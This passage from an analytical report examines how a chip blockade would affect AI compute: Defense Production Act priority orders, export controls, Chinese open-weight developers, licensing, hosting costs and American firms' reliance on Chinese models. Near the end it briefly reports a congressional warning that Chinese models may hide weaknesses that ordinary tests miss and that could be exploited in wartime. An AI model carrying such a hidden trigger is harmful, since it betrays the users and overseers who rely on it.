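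Anthropic would be hard to buy against its founders' wishes, because under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions. A partnership might be easier to arrange than a merger. SpaceX and Cursor have already agreed to share Colossus while they develop models together, and SpaceX has an option to buy Cursor.

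### How governments could redirect chips

The US government could override many private contracts under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put orders needed for national defence ahead of others. A company must fill a "rated" order before an unrated one, even if the unrated customer ordered first. The higher rating, DX, is for a few especially urgent programmes and takes priority over the ordinary rating, DO. If two orders have the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

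Companies generally have to accept rated orders and pass the rating on to their suppliers. A DX order for AI servers could therefore move to the front of the queue at the server maker, Nvidia, Intel and an American packaging plant. The Act protects these companies from damages claims by customers whose orders they have to delay.

The Pentagon uses rated orders routinely, but presidents have also used the Act in civilian emergencies. In January 2001, the government ordered gas companies to keep supplying a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used the Act to obtain ventilators, masks and vaccine supplies. An Indian vaccine maker without a rating complained in 2021 that these orders had left it short of American filters and other materials.

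President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make developers report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude.

Using the Act to reassign working data centres would go much further. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so the government could probably place a rated order for cloud computing. The president could control distribution across the civilian market only after finding that chips were scarce, essential to defence and otherwise unavailable without serious disruption. That would be easy to argue after the loss of Taiwan. But the Act doesn't allow price controls without Congress's approval, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. A cloud company that obeyed an order under the Act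 would usually be protected from its tenants' legal claims too. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, treats government action as force majeure.

Even if the military claimed only a small share of US compute, it could take as much as one large developer uses. If the United States had 36 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, 5% of them would be 1.8 million, about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A military order could take a larger share of new chips. In the worked example, plants outside Taiwan and China finish only 0.7 million GPUs in the first year, so an order for 200,000 would take more than a quarter of them.

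The armed forces might prefer to buy access to a closed model rather than run one themselves. The developer would then keep its chips but have less capacity for other customers. The US government could also give a favoured developer's chip orders a priority rating if it thought better models were essential to defence. If several developers received the same rating, they would still have to compete for early delivery dates.

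Export limits could keep more chips in the United States. In April 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to restrict exports of masks and gloves. In 2025, the Senate voted for a measure that would have made companies offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. In a blockade, the government might go further and block exports of all accelerators finished in America.

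That could be a mistake if South Korea responded in kind. American plants would still need Korean high-bandwidth memory, and the Act gives Washington no power over factories in Korea. The two governments have agreed to help each other with urgent defence orders, but companies take part voluntarily. Korea could reasonably ask for finished accelerators in return for its memory. American developers that rent data centres abroad would face a similar risk, since a host government short of chips might reserve local ones for its own companies or armed forces.

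## How open-weight developers and their users would fare

Most open-weight developers have fewer chips than OpenAI or Google and earn less from each model, so a long shortage could hurt their training badly. Users would be better protected, because models they have already downloaded would keep working. The extent of that protection would depend on whether they rent or own the machines they use.

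### Who makes the leading models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot AI. Fortune (2026) also counts the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan among China's AI developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when the company released its weights in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights.

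Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about four to ten months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found larger gaps. In April, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. It also found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

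The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models do on unfamiliar work.

Kimi K3 did better on general tasks than at hacking. Moonshot claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). The Decoder describes early assessments that put it level with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. The British and American governments jointly tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, and the best American models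 completed 28.5.

### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls have kept Chinese companies from freely buying the best accelerators since October 2022. Their experience is the closest real example of developers losing access to leading-edge chips.

One response by Chinese developers has been to use whatever foreign chips they could get. Moonshot's K2 Thinking model of November 2025 used H800s, according to TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5*. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia sold in China until the US government banned those sales too. Moonshot can also use 20,000 GPUs of the H100's generation through Alibaba, though The Next Web notes that their location is unclear. American officials say the company also bought newer Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud computing, according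 to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

Chinese-made chips are becoming a real alternative. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's accelerators, but Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips. An analyst told Fortune that this would have been "inconceivable" when the export controls began.

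Chinese developers have also found ways to train with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many small networks, or experts. According to SemiAnalysis, it uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot credits a new way of passing information between the model's layers with about 25% higher training efficiency, at less than 2% overhead. It claims that K3 as a whole makes about 2.5 times better use of added compute than K2, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*.

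A developer short of chips could keep improving an old base model for some time through post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which saved the compute needed to pretrain a new one. According to Z.ai, "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

Some of the savings may have come from copying. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen team of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Claude and train on them. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, but The Next Web points out that he offered no evidence.

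The savings in training computation appear large. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

A small number of chips could do that much arithmetic. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 2,000 of them could train a model like K2.5 in about 12 weeks. Developing the model would take more chips, because the final run is only part of the work. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a training cost also "includes exploration, failed experiments, and endless iteration". If the final run used a tenth of the total computation, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would need about 20,000 H100s for 12 weeks. That is a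 lot for a start-up but less than 0.1% of the world's fleet at the start of 2027.

Export controls have caused delays, including to the DeepSeek release that lacked compute, but Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the best closed models. This is encouraging for open-weight developers facing a blockade, but the controls never cut off the supply completely. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of China's compute is still rented abroad, imported or smuggled. Chinese developers could also learn from American models that kept improving, and they would have fewer good answers to copy if closed developers stopped serving foreign customers to save compute.

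A shortage could still narrow the gap if it slowed the leaders more than the followers, because matching an existing model takes much less compute than building the first one of its kind.

### Whether developers would keep releasing weights

A developer with enough chips to train a model but too few to serve it may have a reason to release the weights, because other companies can then serve the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese developers gain from this. By releasing the weights, he says, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for.

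Free use spreads a model but doesn't necessarily pay for the next one. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, two American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, had paid a Chinese developer. State investment and subsidised compute have helped Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some are now trying to earn more from their models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) describes new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

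Large companies have already kept some of their best models closed. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, although its earlier Llama models had done much to make open weights popular.

In a long shortage, companies with their own clouds, such as Alibaba and Meta, would probably release fewer model weights, because they could serve their models themselves and charge for access. Start-ups with few chips would have more reason to keep releasing weights, as long as investors or a government covered their costs. Older and smaller models would be the safest to give away, since they would take few customers from a developer's best model.

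### Whether a war would end access to new Chinese models

Beijing has begun to build the legal means to stop its best models from leaving China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models. The talks covered both open and closed models, but the limits might apply only to future releases.

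The commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that October. The controls would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, according to Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold. Stan says open-source technology would be exempt, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says there would be a simplified licence for it. AsiaOne's version fits better with a state-linked account's explanation that developers would report a release and receive a licence automatically. The same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

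Such a licensing system would let most releases continue in peacetime, but in a war Beijing could stop granting licences. It would also have to stop developers from publishing their weights inside China, because anyone there could copy a public file and send it abroad. Chinese companies would then lose some of the benefit of building on each other's work, which gives Beijing a reason to restrict only the strongest models.

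Washington could also forbid American companies to use new Chinese models, or order American websites to stop distributing them. Western users would therefore probably lose legal access to the best new Chinese models soon after a war began, though they might still get smaller ones. Releases would be more likely to continue during a blockade without fighting.

Neither government could take back models that people had already downloaded. The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model once it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

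Users of closed models don't have this protection. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Straits Times reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

### American and European alternatives

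American companies have the chips to train replacements for Chinese open-weight models but have put less effort into doing so. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as a Qwen model Alibaba released two weeks earlier. The Qwen model scores 146 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's scores 141, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, is much smaller, with 31 billion parameters.

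The most serious American attempt at an open-weight model so far may be Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Tunguz (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, close to that of Moonshot's K2.5. Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, which encourage people to buy its chips. It would have less reason to publish them in a blockade, when it could sell every chip it had anyway, but it would have first access to hardware for training them.

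The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on both price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But the capabilities that make open models useful also worry the government, and Axios reports that the Trump administration appears to be considering ways to regulate open models as they catch up with closed ones.

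Europe has fewer chips and fewer developers. The French company Mistral trained the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s and released the weights in December 2025. Swiss universities trained Apertus, a fully open 70-billion-parameter model, on a public supercomputer the same year.

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At about six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet Apertus was much less capable than the leading open-weight models of its time. Europe could therefore keep training open models on its public supercomputers during a blockade, but it would need better data and more experienced engineers to make models that could replace the Chinese ones.

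American or European companies could also post-train the last weights that Moonshot or DeepSeek released before a war, if their governments allowed it. As GLM-5.3 shows, post-training an existing base model can improve it a great deal.

### Hosting a large model

A copy of a model is cheap to store, but running it takes enough fast memory to hold all the weights. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits for each, divided by eight. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB, so holding the weights alone takes seven.

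Kimi K2.5 has one trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). Like K3, it uses only a few of its experts for each token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
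| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 16 GB | 1 |

A host also needs memory for the text of each user's conversation so far. It would normally run K2.5 on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which leaves 140 GB for these conversations. Kimi K3 would need at least three such servers, or fewer, newer chips with more memory each.

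One server is enough to keep K2.5 available, and the world would still have millions of suitable chips during a blockade. Old 80 GB A100s could also run the model, though more slowly. Cost would make it difficult to serve many people.

Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $192,000 at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour each. If rents doubled in the first year of a blockade, that would rise to about $384,000. Independent hosts such as Together and Fireworks would be more exposed than cloud companies that own their chips, to the extent that these hosts rent theirs on short contracts. Some might lose their machines altogether if a closed developer offered more when their contracts ended.

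Higher rents could also remove much of the price advantage of open-weight models. Tunguz found in July 2026 that the typical leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. The next table shows what would happen if rents doubled and each company passed on exactly the extra cost. It assumes that chips make up 80% of an independent host's price, because competition leaves little profit, and 48% of a closed developer's price, which is the share of revenue that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

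| Price of the same work | Before | After rents double |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $100 | $148 |
| Typical open-weight model | $85 | $153 |
| Cheapest open-weight model | $10 | $18 |

The typical open-weight model would become slightly more expensive than the closed one, while the cheapest would still be a bargain. Closed developers might raise their prices by more than their costs rise, since customers would have few alternatives, and that would help companies that host open-weight models. Either way, users would have a strong reason to choose small, efficient models.

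Licences could add to the hosts' problems. If a Chinese developer required a large host to sign a separate agreement, wartime sanctions might make the agreement illegal. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes K3's licence as a modified version of a permissive one, so the effect would depend on the modifications. A Chinese developer would have little chance of enforcing its terms in an American court during a war, but a cautious company might still avoid the model.

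### Running a model locally

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 15 GB, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The remaining 9 GB has to hold the conversation and some other data. A typical model of this size uses about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so 8 GB for the conversation could hold roughly 30,000 tokens, the length of a long report.

Memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text, because the computer rereads the weights for every token. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 24 GB graphics card from 2022, can read about 1,000 GB a second, so it could produce at most 67 tokens a second with a 15 GB model. That is much faster than people read. An ordinary PC without a graphics card might read 90 GB a second from its main memory and produce 6 tokens a second, which is slow but usable.

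Mixture-of-experts models suit ordinary PCs better. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so the PC reads 1.5 GB per token instead of 15 GB. This raises the theoretical limit to 60 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, but many people could run such a model on a computer they already owned if it had enough memory.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. People who run models on their own computers could therefore keep fairly capable AI during a blockade, but their models would stop improving unless developers kept releasing small ones.

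People who didn't own suitable hardware would have trouble buying it. TSMC makes the processors on Nvidia's recent gaming cards. Factories outside Taiwan could finish the cards, but their processors would need the same few remaining leading-edge wafers as accelerators. PCs would be scarce too, because AMD and Apple also rely on TSMC, and memory was already expensive in 2026.

A blockade could push the prices of gaming cards higher than the 2020–22 shortage did, partly because businesses would also want them. A company could use one 24 GB card to run a small model for a few employees, and would pay more for it than most gamers could. Most gaming cards have less than 24 GB, so many owners would have to use smaller models or run them more slowly from main memory.

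### American companies' reliance on Chinese models

The congressional report of November 2026 gives the best evidence of how much American businesses depend on Chinese open-weight models. The committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and concluded that these models were already widely used but that much of that use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

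Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny reports that one handles about 80,000 conversations a day and another summarises about 250,000 support cases. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Fortune that the company was moving "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi because it was better and cheaper.

The report compares these models to the network equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees fear that removing Chinese models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

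Part of that comparison doesn't hold in a blockade, because Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States and has no contract that a Chinese company could cancel. Its assistant would probably need only a few eight-GPU servers. If each of the 80,000 daily conversations took 1,000 tokens of output, the assistant would produce about 930 tokens a second on average and perhaps 3,000 at busy times. One eight-GPU server can produce thousands of tokens a second when it answers many users at once.

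Airbnb would lose access to the next Qwen model and any corrections from Alibaba. An old model can summarise support cases for years, but companies that use one for programming or security would fall behind competitors with newer models. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That would matter more in a war, when Beijing might have a reason to exploit a hidden weakness and American users could no longer switch to a corrected version.

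The most abrupt loss might come from a US government ban on Chinese models at the start of a war. Companies using those models would have to replace them just as every alternative became more expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing an adapted model can take months of work. A company could shorten that by testing an American or European model in advance and keeping a copy of its weights, but it would still need enough chips to run the replacement, which might be larger or less efficient than the Chinese one.
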